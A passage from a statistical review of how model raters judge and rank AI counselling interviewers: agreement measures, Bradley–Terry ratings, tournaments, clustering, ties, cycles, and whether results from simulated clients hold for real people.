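Chen and colleagues picked four dimensions at random for each of the 30 comparisons, which gave 120 verdicts. They grouped the comparisons by the models' ranks and calculated kappa for each group.

| Models compared | Model rater and counsellor 1 | Model rater and counsellor 2 | The two counsellors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from the top six, one from the bottom six | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
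| Two from the bottom six | 0.748 | 0.765 | 0.879 |
| Two from the top six | 0.576 | 0.569 | 0.845 |

The near-perfect agreement in the first row is weak evidence of the rater's skill. The top model won 82% of its comparisons and the bottom one 5%, so a rater that always picked the more fluent interviewer might have done as well.

The last row matters most, because people mostly use rankings to choose among the leaders. On these pairs, the counsellors' kappa with each other fell only from 0.96 to 0.85, while the model's kappa with either counsellor fell from about 1 to 0.57. The two counsellors therefore disagreed about 16% as often as chance would predict, and the model and either counsellor about 43% as often. If chance agreement was similar, the model disagreed with each counsellor almost three times as often as they disagreed with each other. Chen and colleagues consider the lower agreement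 on these pairs unsurprising, since the counsellors also agreed least on them. But the difficulty of the pairs can't account for the model's higher rate of disagreement, since the counsellors judged the same ones.

The paper's introduction gives a kappa above 0.7 for the agreement, which is true of the two easier groups but not of the strongest models. But the samples are small. If the three groups were equal in size, each had 40 verdicts from ten comparisons, and the four verdicts on each comparison are not independent.

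### ESC-Judge: what the 86% is based on

Madani and Srihari report that, excluding ties, ESC-Judge matched human verdicts in 86% of cases for exploration, 83% for insight and 85% for action. The human raters, two PhD students with no stated clinical training, compared 100 pairs of transcripts on all nine dimensions.

| Stage | Match on single dimensions | Match after combining the stage's dimensions |
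|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 88% of 230 verdicts | 24 of 28 |
| Insight | 73% of 242 verdicts | 24 of 29 |
| Action | 74% of 322 verdicts | 23 of 27 |

The headline figures come from the last column, where the numbers are tiny. The Wilson interval shows how uncertain they are. For a proportion p out of n cases, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

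For exploration, p is 24/28 = 0.857, which gives (0.926 ± 0.147) / 1.137, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 94%. At 69%, nearly a third of the verdicts would be wrong by the students' standard.

The paper doesn't define a case in these totals. A case may be one student's judgment of a pair of interviewers, averaged over several clients. Six interviewers make 15 pairs, so two students would produce 30 results, and dropping a few ties would leave 27 to 29. If this is the right definition, the 86% describes agreement about which interviewer is better overall, which is easier to judge than which of two particular sessions is better. The two students' results for the same pair of interviewers would also not be independent, so the real uncertainty would be greater than the interval suggests.

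The model's agreement with the students on single dimensions ranged from 91% for empathic understanding to 58% (41 of 71 verdicts) for assessing readiness for insight. The interval for the lowest figure runs from 46% to 69%, so the model may have done no better than chance. Readiness is largely a matter of timing, which a rater has to infer from small signs in the client's messages, while empathy shows in the interviewer's wording. The students may also have been unreliable judges of readiness. Madani and Srihari describe the model as having human-level reliability, but they don't report how often the two students agreed with each other in this test.

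Many of the comparisons were also probably easy. In nine of the 15 possible pairs, only one interviewer had instructions based on Hill's model, and the instructed interviewers consistently won. A rater could pick the winner in most of those pairs by recognising the style that the instructions produce.

Discarding ties raises the match further. Suppose the students pick a winner in 100 pairs, while the model picks a winner in 70 and calls 30 ties. If it agrees with the students on 60 of those 70, the reported match is 86%. Counting each tie as half right, as the ESC-Judge score does, would give (60 + 15) / 100 = 75%. Because ESC-Judge records contradictory verdicts as ties, the discarded cases include those where the model was least reliable. Leaving out ties also changed agreement among the model raters in *MindTailor* a lot.

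### Matching a majority is easier than matching one person

The two experts in *What Users Cannot See* agreed with each other on endorsement at a weighted kappa of only 0.40, while two model raters reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average. The paper warns against concluding that the models did better than the experts. Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks, so the average is easier to match than either expert.

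The same happens with majority votes. Suppose three experts each pick the better interviewer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. Their majority is right about 90% of the time, so a model that is also right 80% of the time agrees with it on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs. The model looks better than an expert because it agrees with the majority more often than two experts agree with each other, even though it is only as accurate as one expert.

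This affects two nearly equal figures in HEART, both from 1,125 comparisons: model raters agreed with people 78.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 79.5% of the time. HEART calculates the first figure by checking whether the majority of the model raters matched the majority of the five human raters for each pair. If the second figure is the agreement between two individuals, the figures are not comparable. By the arithmetic above, people who agree with each other 79.5% of the time would match the majority of five others about 87% of the time. But if all the disagreement came from pairs on which everyone was guessing, they would match it only 79.5% of the time. The true rate is probably in between, so the model raters may well be somewhat worse than a typical human rater.

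The drop to 61.3% agreement on ambiguous pairs is not entirely due to the model raters, because HEART defines these pairs partly by the lack of a clear human consensus. With angry or resistant clients, agreement was 76%.

In DischargeSim, the nurse and the physician agreed on 42 of 49 cases (85.7%), and the model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the experts on 39 (79.6%, kappa 0.59). This three-case difference could easily be chance. Yao and colleagues derived the model's preference from the scores it gave each conversation, instead of having it choose between them.

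*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) used the same method in a larger study of conversations about dementia care. Three people judged each of 400 pairs, and the model's scores agreed with the majority's verdict in 81.3% of them (95% interval about 77% to 85%, kappa 0.64). The gap between the model's two scores, which a simple choice of A or B would not have recorded, also tended to be larger when people more clearly preferred one conversation (correlation 0.66).

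### A rater that never changed its answer

Beikzadeh and colleagues included a better human baseline, comparing each clinician with the majority of the other five and averaging the results. This leave-one-out baseline shows how well a typical panel member would do in the model's place. These figures exclude ties.

| Criterion | One clinician against the other five | Model against all six |
|---|---|---|
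| Safety | 80.0% | 71.6% |
| Overall preference | 65.5% | 70.3% |

The comparison slightly favours the model rater, because a majority of six is a little more stable than a majority of five. The model rater still did clearly worse than the clinicians on safety. It appears to have done better than them on overall preference, but it did so by choosing the newly trained model every time.

The model rater, GPT-5, answered in the role of 50 different patients, and the majority of their votes decided its preference. It preferred the trained model for nearly all of the 600 test posts, and Beikzadeh and colleagues chose the 100 validation posts to reflect that. GPT-5 was therefore almost certain to disagree with the clinicians whenever they preferred the original model. The clinicians' majority preferred the trained model in 64 of the 91 cases without a tie, and GPT-5 agreed with them in all 64,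 an agreement rate of 70.3%. It disagreed with them in the other 27, where they preferred the original.

Different measures of agreement give very different impressions of these 91 verdicts. The last two values in the table follow from the counts.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 70% |
| Kappa, with the two models as categories | 0 |
| Kappa, with left and right as categories | about 0.41 |
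| Gwet's AC1 | about 0.60 |

Kappa is zero because a rater that always names the same model agrees with the clinicians exactly as often as chance predicts. If the researchers had recorded the verdicts as "left" and "right", the random placement would have made both answers equally common, and kappa for the same verdicts would have been fairly good. Any study that records verdicts as A or B by position could therefore miss this fault. Beikzadeh and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, whose correction for chance is less sensitive to one answer being common. AC1 is a reasonable measure of how often raters agree, but here it is fairly high for a rater that never distinguished one case from another.

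GPT-5 preferred the same model as the clinicians but greatly overstated that model's lead. The clinicians favored it by about 70 to 30, while GPT-5 favored it by close to 100 to 0. On safety, where GPT-5's answers varied, it was generally more accurate when the clinicians agreed more strongly with one another.

### What a fair test of a model rater requires

The pairs used to test a model rater against experts should resemble the pairs it will judge. If a team wants to rank leading interviewers on full sessions, agreement on single replies or on pairs of unequal models is weak evidence that the rater can do so. The sample should also include enough cases in which experts preferred the model that usually loses, and the team should report the rater's accuracy on those cases separately.

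The experts should judge the same material as the model, using the same definitions and without seeing its verdicts. Having them judge some pairs twice, weeks apart, would show how often experts disagree with their own earlier verdicts, which Jafari and colleagues' study does not measure. This inconsistency limits how closely any model rater can be expected to match the experts.

The team should then compare the model and each expert against the same standard. With six experts, it could leave out one at a time and measure how often that expert and the model each match the majority of the other five. The team should count ties, ideally in a full table showing who chose A, B or tie. It should also report each dimension separately, because an average of 58% for readiness and 91% for empathy would not describe either accurately.

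Such a test needs far more than 28 cases. To estimate a match rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, the number of independent pairs is:

n = 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 / 0.05)² ≈ 246

If an expert needs 20 minutes to read and judge two full sessions, the comparisons would take 82 hours and cost almost $25,000 per expert at the rate Beikzadeh and colleagues paid. This cost helps explain why published tests are so small. A team could save money by having experts spend most of their time on close pairs, where the model is most likely to be wrong.

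A majority vote is a poor standard if the experts hold different principles. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical outlook beforehand, so that researchers can report verdicts by outlook instead of merging them. The model's agreement with each expert is also worth reporting separately. In PsychAgent, the model rater's weighted kappa was 0.88 with one human rater and 0.77 with the other, a difference that an average would have hidden. If a model rater always agreed with the psychiatrist who puts safety first, it would favour interviewers who send Marta to her doctor, and anyone using its ranking would need to know that.

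## From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest summary of many verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons that one interviewer model wins. It is unreliable with few comparisons. If model A beats model B with 60 of 100 clients, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the two could be almost equal. With 25 clients, the number in the ESC-Judge experiment, the interval around a 60% win rate runs from 41% to 79%.

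Researchers can work out in advance how many independent pairs they need to tell a true win rate p from 50%. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the power), the number is:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

For a true win rate of 60%, this gives 194 pairs. The number falls to 47 for a 70% win rate and rises to about 780 for a 55% win rate. Leading models are often this close, so a test with 100 clients will frequently fail to separate them.

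A win rate also depends on the opponents. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons against strong opponents may be better than one that wins 70% against weak ones. When some models are never compared directly, a ranking has to account for how strong each model's opponents were.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives every interviewer model a strength, π. The chance that model i beats model j is its share of their combined strength:

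P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The odds that i beats j are therefore πᵢ / πⱼ, and odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. This rule allows comparisons between interviewers that were never paired directly. It is also the model's main assumption, and real verdicts may not follow it.

Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of strength, θ = ln π, which turns the formula into:

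P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Only differences between the θ values matter, so researchers can choose any value for the average. To fit the model, a computer looks for the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, it maximises the log-likelihood:

ℓ(θ) = Σ wᵢⱼ × ln P(i beats j)

The sum covers every pair in both directions. At the maximum, each model's expected wins against the opponents it met equal its actual wins. Readers can easily check a published ranking by comparing the two totals.

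The last step converts the θ values to the scale familiar from chess:

rating = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × (θ − average θ)

A 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated model, and a 100-point gap means it has a 64% chance of winning. The value 1500 is a convention.

Suppose three interviewer models have each interviewed the same 100 clients, and a rater has compared every pair of sessions once. The middle column of the table shows the results, and the last column shows the fitted model's predictions.

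| Pair | Actual wins | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 57–43 |
| B against C | 70–30 | 67–33 |
| A against C | 70–30 | 73–27 |

The first two results imply that A should beat C 78% of the time (odds of 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5), but A won only 70%. No set of strengths reproduces all three results, so the fit only approximates each one. It still matches the total wins of 130 for A, 110 for B and 60 for C. The ratings are 1574 for A, 1525 for B and 1401 for C.

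### Why one fit is better than many updates

The original Elo system updates both players' ratings after every game, so the result depends on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, with K (which scales the update) set to 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. Because B is now rated lower, its win moves 17.5 points from A to B, which leaves B ahead by 1001.5 to 998.5. If B wins first, A finishes ahead.

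An interviewer model stays the same throughout a test, so its hundredth session is no more informative than its first. A single Bradley–Terry fit suits this case because it uses all the verdicts at once and ignores their order. Giving recent games more influence makes sense for chess players, who improve or decline.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The website first published Elo scores, then switched to Bradley–Terry values because they are better for statistical estimation. The two methods can give similar ratings. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied both to the same 1,571 clinician preferences among 12 models, and the ratings correlated at 0.95. Even with a correlation that high, models next to each other in the ranking could still swap places.

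### PsychePass's tournament

In a full round robin, every model meets every other, so 12 models require 66 pairings. The number of pairings grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Chen and colleagues instead used a Swiss tournament, a format from chess in which each round pairs competitors with similar records. Four rounds of six matches covered 24 of the 66 pairings.

In each match, the rater compared the two models' sessions with each of the 100 clients, in both orders. The 24 matches therefore required 4,800 comparisons (24 × 100 × 2). Each comparison covered 12 dimensions, which makes 57,600 verdicts. A round robin would have needed 13,200 comparisons.

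Pairing models of similar strength is efficient because lopsided matches add little information. The information that one comparison adds about the gap between two models is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the stronger model's chance of winning. This product is 0.25 for an even match but less than 0.05 when one model wins 95% of the time, so an even match provides about as much information as five such lopsided ones.

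The drawback is that the format concentrates comparisons where the rater is weakest. In PsychePass, the rater agreed least with human counsellors about strong models of similar rank. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a rater's changing verdicts on close pairs are less worrying than they look, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts them and they average out. A changed verdict on a very unequal pair is much stronger evidence of a faulty rater. The argument holds for random errors but not for a steady bias, which would not average out.

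Chen and colleagues tested the Swiss format on six models. Each model took part in 600 comparisons rather than the 1,000 in a full round robin, and the final ratings did not differ significantly. They report that the ratings settled about twice as fast. The test was easier than the main tournament, though, because it covered 60% of the possible pairings (9 of 15), while the main tournament covered 36%.

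The leaderboard below covers models from late 2025, so it doesn't show which current model interviews best. The last six models are specialised for counselling or psychology.

| Model | Rating | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 143 | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 138 | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 126 | 69.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 114 | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 104 | 50.4% |
| PsyLLM | 90 | 46.2% |
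| SoulChat2.0 | 89 | 45.6% |
| Crispers-14B | 85 | 43.7% |
| PsycoLLM | 67 | 26.8% |
| Psyche-R1 | 61 | 20.9% |
| EmoLLM V3.0 | 44 | 4.8% |

### Ratings that do not match the win rates

Chen and colleagues set the average rating at 100 and state the same 400-point scale as above. On that scale, the 99 points between GPT-5.2 and EmoLLM mean that GPT-5.2 should win:

1 / (1 + 10^(−99/400)) = 0.64

EmoLLM should therefore beat the best model 36% of the time and its nearest rival, Psyche-R1, 48% of the time. Its win rate should have been between those two figures whichever four opponents it met, but it was 4.77%. A win rate that low against opponents that all had the same rating would imply a rating about 520 points below theirs.

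The top of the table has the same problem. GPT-5.2 should have won between 51% and 64% of its comparisons, but it won 82%. Ties can't explain the mismatch, since they made up less than 5% of verdicts on most dimensions.

The paper doesn't explain why expected wins differ from actual wins, which a completed fit of the stated formula would have matched. The published ratings may use a different scale, in which case the order is sound and only the size of the gaps is misleading. Or the fitting may have stopped early. The procedure starts every model at 100 and moves the ratings apart step by step, so stopping early would leave them bunched together. It would also leave the correction for opponents' strength incomplete, so models with similar ratings could be in the wrong order.

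The broad result still holds, because the win rates put the 12 models in the same order as the ratings. The Swiss format makes those win rates more convincing, since it increasingly matched GPT-5.2 with strong opponents and EmoLLM with weak ones. But the ratings are unsuitable for estimating how often one model would beat another.

*HEART* has a similar mismatch. GPT-5 is rated 269 points above the lowest-ranked competitor, which implies an 82% chance of beating it, but GPT-5's win rate against the whole field was 86%. This mismatch may have a simpler explanation, which is that the win rates come only from model raters, while the ratings may also draw on human verdicts.

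### Verdicts that share a client

The 57,600 verdicts come from only 1,200 sessions, one for each combination of model and client, so the ranking is less precise than the number of verdicts suggests. Each session counts towards 96 verdicts because it is compared with four opponents, in two orders, on twelve dimensions. If GPT-5.2 asked Li Hua an unusually good question by luck, that question could affect all 96.

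Verdicts about the same client also tend to agree because a client may simply suit one interviewer. The standard correction for such clusters is:

effective number = number of verdicts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of verdicts per client, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts about the same client. In PsychePass, one pair of models has 2,400 verdicts, 24 per client. If ρ were 0.3, these would be equivalent to only about 304 independent verdicts, and a win rate of 55% would have an interval from 49% to 61%. Treating all 2,400 as independent would narrow the interval to 53% to 57%, making a difference that could be due to chance look certain.

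Researchers don't have to guess ρ. They can resample whole clients, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 clients at random from the 100, allowing repeats.
2. Include every verdict about each drawn client, and include them twice if the client was drawn twice.
3. Fit the Bradley–Terry model again and record the gap between each pair of models.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded gaps is the interval.

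Because all the verdicts about a client enter or leave a resample together, the variation between the fits reflects the number of clients rather than the number of verdicts. It also includes chance variation between sessions, since each session belongs to one client. It can't include variation from the choice of rater, because DeepSeek-R1 gave every PsychePass verdict and each resample would contain the same biases. With a panel of human raters, researchers would need to allow for shared raters as well as shared clients.

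Chen and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their ratings, so readers can't tell whether the four-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 reflects a real difference. For Chatbot Arena, Chiang and colleagues set a model's rank at one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank.

The uncertainty formula in *HEART* ignores clustering. It sets the standard error of a model's θ at √(1/n), where n is the number of comparisons involving that model. If HEART's 42,000 comparisons were spread evenly over its 18 competitors, n would be about 4,700 and the standard error 2.5 rating points. The 7.8-point gap between GPT-5 (1611.8) and Polaris 4.0 (1604.0) would then have a margin of error of about 7 points, making GPT-5 the clear winner.

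This formula understates the standard error even for independent comparisons. One comparison gives at most a quarter of a unit of information about θ, so the standard error is at least √(4/n), twice HEART's figure. The margin of error on the gap is then about 14 points, too wide to distinguish first place from second. The comparisons also share 300 conversation histories, which probably widens the margin further. Elsewhere, HEART describes a better method, bootstraps that resample whole conversations, so it is unclear which intervals a reader should rely on.

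In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about windows and doors, either in an interview with an AI or in a fixed questionnaire. GPT-4o then compared 1,000 pairs of transcripts for each block of questions. The pairs came from only 139 AI interviews and 154 questionnaires, so each participant appeared about seven times. The researchers therefore calculated standard errors that account for this clustering among both interview and questionnaire participants.

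For breadth of answers in the first block, the AI interviews won 54.4% of pairs and the questionnaires 42.4%, a lead of 12 points. The clustered interval runs from −1.5 to 25.5, so the lead could be due to chance. Treating the 1,000 pairs as independent would have given an interval of about 6 to 18 and made the lead look secure, but they held only about as much information as 200 independent pairs. The larger leads, such as 81 points for breadth in the block about the purchase, were still distinguishable from zero after the correction for clustering.

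### Ties

The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for ties. The usual solution, which Chen and colleagues use, is to count each tie as half a win for both sides. This is simple, but it shrinks the gaps between ratings. Suppose A wins 67% of comparisons against B, loses 17% and ties 17%. Excluding ties, A's odds of winning are 4 to 1, which is a rating gap of 241 points. Counting ties as half-wins gives A a score of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, and reduces the gap to 191 points.

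Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe models that treat a tie as a third outcome. In one of them, published by Davidson in 1970, the chance of a tie is:

P(tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

The value ν sets how common ties are overall, and ties become rarer as the models' strengths move apart. In a full round robin, this method ranks the models in the same order as counting each tie as half a win, so the choice mainly affects the size of the gaps between models.

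A single ν for all pairs may not be enough. When Ameli and colleagues applied such models to Chatbot Arena, the errors for ties exceeded 10%, and letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs gave a much better fit. Counselling comparisons could need the same change, since two interviewers with very similar styles may tie more often than two equally good ones with different styles.

### Cycles

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the winner in each of these pairings won 60% of the time, the fitted model would give all three interviewers the same score and predict 50% for every pair. Cycles in individual verdicts are fairly common, and may arise either because the rater is inconsistent or because the three interviewers have different strengths.

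*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) counted cycles in verdicts on answers to general instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the rater, 4.0% of instructions produced a cycle when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every case. Random verdicts would produce a rate of 25%. Position bias was partly responsible for the cycles, but GPT-4-Turbo also produced them on instructions where its preferences stayed the same in both orders of the answers.

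When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 models, but smaller inconsistencies did. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

Such discrepancies matter most when researchers compare every model with one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the fixed opponent, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. A round robin with a Bradley–Terry fit avoids relying on a single opponent. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, but only from 0.950 to 0.964. To save comparisons when a new model joins a leaderboard of M models, they matched it with about log₂ M well-chosen opponents, or about five for a leaderboard of 20. The results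 were almost the same as with a full round robin.

The models used as raters in that study are now old, but later work suggests that the problem is not just noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that random variation around a single ranking could not explain language models' inconsistent choices for any combination of model and dataset tested. The study concerns preferences in general, so it gives no rate of inconsistency for counselling transcripts.

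Some studies give the Bradley–Terry model a probability for each pair, such as 0.8 for A, instead of only the winner. Both methods would give the same ranking if the probabilities were consistent with one another, but a rater's probabilities can be inconsistent even when its choices look reasonable. In *Who can we trust?*, using only the winner often worked as well as or better than using probabilities with raters such as DeepSeek-LLM-7B, but Xu and colleagues found probabilities more accurate with GPT-4-Turbo. A team should therefore test both methods on its own rater.

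Researchers can also check whether a single scale fits their verdicts. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fits the Bradley–Terry model to some of the comparisons and uses it to predict the rest. If the Bradley–Terry model predicts them less accurately than each pair's raw win rate does, one strength per language model is probably too simple. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) instead adds a term for cycles. Passing the check doesn't prove that the ranking is right, because a rater that always prefers the longer transcript would be perfectly consistent.

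### One number for many skills

Cycles can arise even with a perfectly consistent rater. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of how models learn from preferences, points out that this happens when different qualities decide different comparisons. Suppose a rater ranks three interviewers on Hill's stages:

| Stage | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | A | B | C |
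| Insight | B | C | A |
| Action | C | A | B |

Interviewer A beats B on two of the three stages, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Each stage gives a clear ranking, but deciding each pair by a majority of stages produces a cycle. More clients would not remove the cycle, and an overall rating would show the three interviewers as equal even though they perform differently by stage.

The separate stage scores in ESC-Judge avoid this problem, although a cycle could still occur among the three dimensions within a stage.

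PsychePass shows that an overall rating can hide large differences between models on separate measures. Gemini 3 Pro ranks second overall and Claude Opus 4.5 third, but Claude leads on crisis handling by 144 to 116, and Gemini leads on diversity of language by 148 to 92. A plain average of the twelve ratings puts Gemini ahead by 152.6 to 146.0. If a clinic ignored diversity of language and counted crisis handling twice, the same verdicts would put Claude ahead by 150.3 to 149.9. A team that publishes an overall rating should state its weights and publish the separate ratings too, as Chen and colleagues do.

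Pooling raters loses information in a similar way. If A wins 70% of verdicts, every rater may lean slightly towards A, or 70% of the raters may always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise verdicts alone cannot identify such a mixture of tastes, and that raters would have to rank at least three responses at a time. Recording who gave each verdict also helps, because many verdicts from one rater show a pattern in that rater's preferences.

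## Whether a win in simulation predicts results with real people

A ranking can fit the raters' verdicts perfectly and still describe only how interviewers perform with simulated clients. To learn whether it also holds for real people, researchers have to test the same systems with both groups and compare the results. Two large studies did this and reached almost opposite conclusions.

### Five interviewers and 450 people

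Ivey and colleagues tested InterviewPlayground, whose simulated participants have traits and searchable memories, with five AI interviewers from earlier research. All ran on GPT-5.4 mini and differed only in their instructions and the programs around the model. Each interviewed 30 people on each of three subjects: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and generative AI in office work. That made 15 studies with 450 people, who gave spoken answers for up to half an hour. In 15 matching studies, the same interviewers questioned simulated participants.

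The researchers averaged each measure within each study, then correlated the 15 human averages with the 15 simulated ones. The mean correlation over 12 measures was 0.86.

| Measure | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive remarks by the interviewer | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Leading questions | 0.98 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Coherence of the questions | 0.95 | 0.84–0.98 |
| Planned topics covered | 0.95 | 0.85–0.98 |
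| Number of turns | 0.94 | 0.84–0.98 |
| Adaptiveness to the answers | 0.92 | 0.78–0.97 |
| Relevant answers outside the planned topics | 0.90 | 0.71–0.97 |
| Unclear questions | 0.85 | 0.60–0.95 |
| Length of answers | 0.85 | 0.61–0.95 |
| Volume of relevant material | 0.74 | 0.37–0.91 |
| Participant's overall experience | 0.67 | 0.25–0.88 |
| Participant's comfort | 0.60 | 0.13–0.85 |

Many of the highest correlations concern the interviewer's own behaviour, which is the easiest thing to predict because an interviewer that makes many supportive remarks to simulated clients will also make them to real people. For eight of the measures, the same model rater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored both the human and the simulated transcripts. If it overrated one interviewer's coherence, it probably did so in both sets, which would raise the correlation. The human scores came from the participants themselves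 only for comfort and overall experience, and those two correlations are the lowest.

A correlation can be turned into the chance that simulation puts two interviewers in the right order. If the scores follow a bell curve, that chance is:

share of pairs in the right order = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.95 gives 90%, and 0.60 gives 70%. For comfort, the interval runs from 54%, barely better than chance, to 82%. Even this interval may be too optimistic, because each interviewer appears in three of the 15 studies, so the studies are not fully independent.

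Ivey and colleagues read the transcripts with the lowest comfort ratings. Both people and simulated participants who preferred not to disclose much disliked detailed questions on sensitive subjects such as discrimination. The simulated participants tended to object during the interview, and the interviewer moved on. People more often said nothing to the interviewer, then reported the question or left a note in the survey afterwards. The simulated participants were less polite than people here, whereas simulated counselling clients are usually too cooperative.

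A client who hides discomfort misleads both the interviewer and the rater. A real client like Marta might answer the question about her shaking hands, thank the interviewer and never come back, yet her transcript would look like a smooth session.

The simulation did expose other faults correctly. Repetitive questioning was the most common cause of a bad experience for both real and simulated participants. One real participant complained of hearing the same question for the sixth time, and a simulated one complained after about the fifth.

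The overall result also held when different models played the participants. Six of the seven models gave average correlations between 0.77 and 0.86, and the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, gave 0.62. But the correlation for comfort was 0.37 with one Qwen model and 0.96 with a smaller Qwen model. A difference that large suggests that 15 studies are too few to measure how well simulation predicts comfort.

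This study is the best evidence so far that simulation can predict how interviewers perform with real people, but it doesn't by itself validate a clinical ranking. The participants were answering research questions and had not come for help. The raters scored each transcript on its own, so the study didn't test pairwise verdicts. It also compared five designs built on one language model, while a tournament such as PsychePass compares different models.

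The simulation also had an advantage because Ivey and colleagues set its mix of traits using survey answers from the same 450 people whose results it was meant to predict. They had fixed the rest of the design beforehand, but a team working with a new population would have no such survey.

### Simulated users who did better than people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reported a much less favourable result. In the experiment, 1,298 adults in the UK acted out medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Most could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home. Participants then chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers repeated the experiment with a language model playing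 the user.

The simulated users chose the right course of action in 57% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 61%. For people who consulted the same models, the figures were below 45% and below 35%. The simulated users also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were right about the course of action in all ten runs or in none.

Simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated users did 10 percentage points better on the course of action, people did only 2 to 3 points better, and this relationship was clearly above zero only for GPT-4o. Simulated users' scores for naming conditions were unrelated to people's scores.

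Part of the reason is that people left out details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the human conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

More information was lost after the model had given its advice. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in 73% of its conversations and GPT-4o in 66%, yet people who had used Command R+ named fewer relevant conditions in their final answers than those who had used GPT-4o. The differences are small, but a rater who looked for relevant conditions in the transcripts would probably have chosen Command R+.

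The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most of Ivey and colleagues' measures describe the conversation, while Bean and colleagues measured what people took away from it. Bean and colleagues' simulated user was also much simpler, with the whole scenario in its prompt and no mechanism for forgetting or withholding facts. Their models date from 2024, and their participants were acting. Their comparison was between scenarios, so it doesn't show whether simulation would have ranked the three models correctly.

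### Empathy without the diagnosis

Even in simulation, the interviewer that sounds best may not learn the most about the patient. *MentalHospital* built its simulated patients from 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records, against which an interviewer's answers can be checked. Each interviewer had to question the patient, order examinations, write a clinical note, make a diagnosis and plan treatment. The study compared 12 language models with eight experts (five psychiatrists and three psychology experts) and 14 medical trainees. Model raters trained on clinicians' preferences scored the quality of their work from 1 to 5.

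| | Experts | Trainees | GPT-5.5 | QwQ-32B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts found in the interview | 82% | 78% | 69% | 30% | 26% |
| Score for identifying the disorder | 83% | 73% | 50% | 26% | 3% |
| Interviewing professionalism | 4.25 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.72 | 2.57 |
| Expressed empathy | 1.22 | 1.63 | 1.50 | 2.13 | 2.16 |
| Diagnostic rigour | 2.54 | 2.33 | 2.21 | 3.14 | 2.15 |

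MedGemma-4B had the highest empathy score but almost never identified the disorder. Among the 11 models with published scores, those that found more of the recorded facts tended to score lower for empathy, with a rank correlation of about −0.5. Eleven models are too few to establish a general rule, but these results don't support using empathy as a proxy for competence.

The scores for diagnostic rigour are more worrying, because they are meant to reflect competence. QwQ-32B scored well above the experts for rigour even though its diagnoses were far worse, so a rater can evidently mistake a thorough explanation for a correct one.

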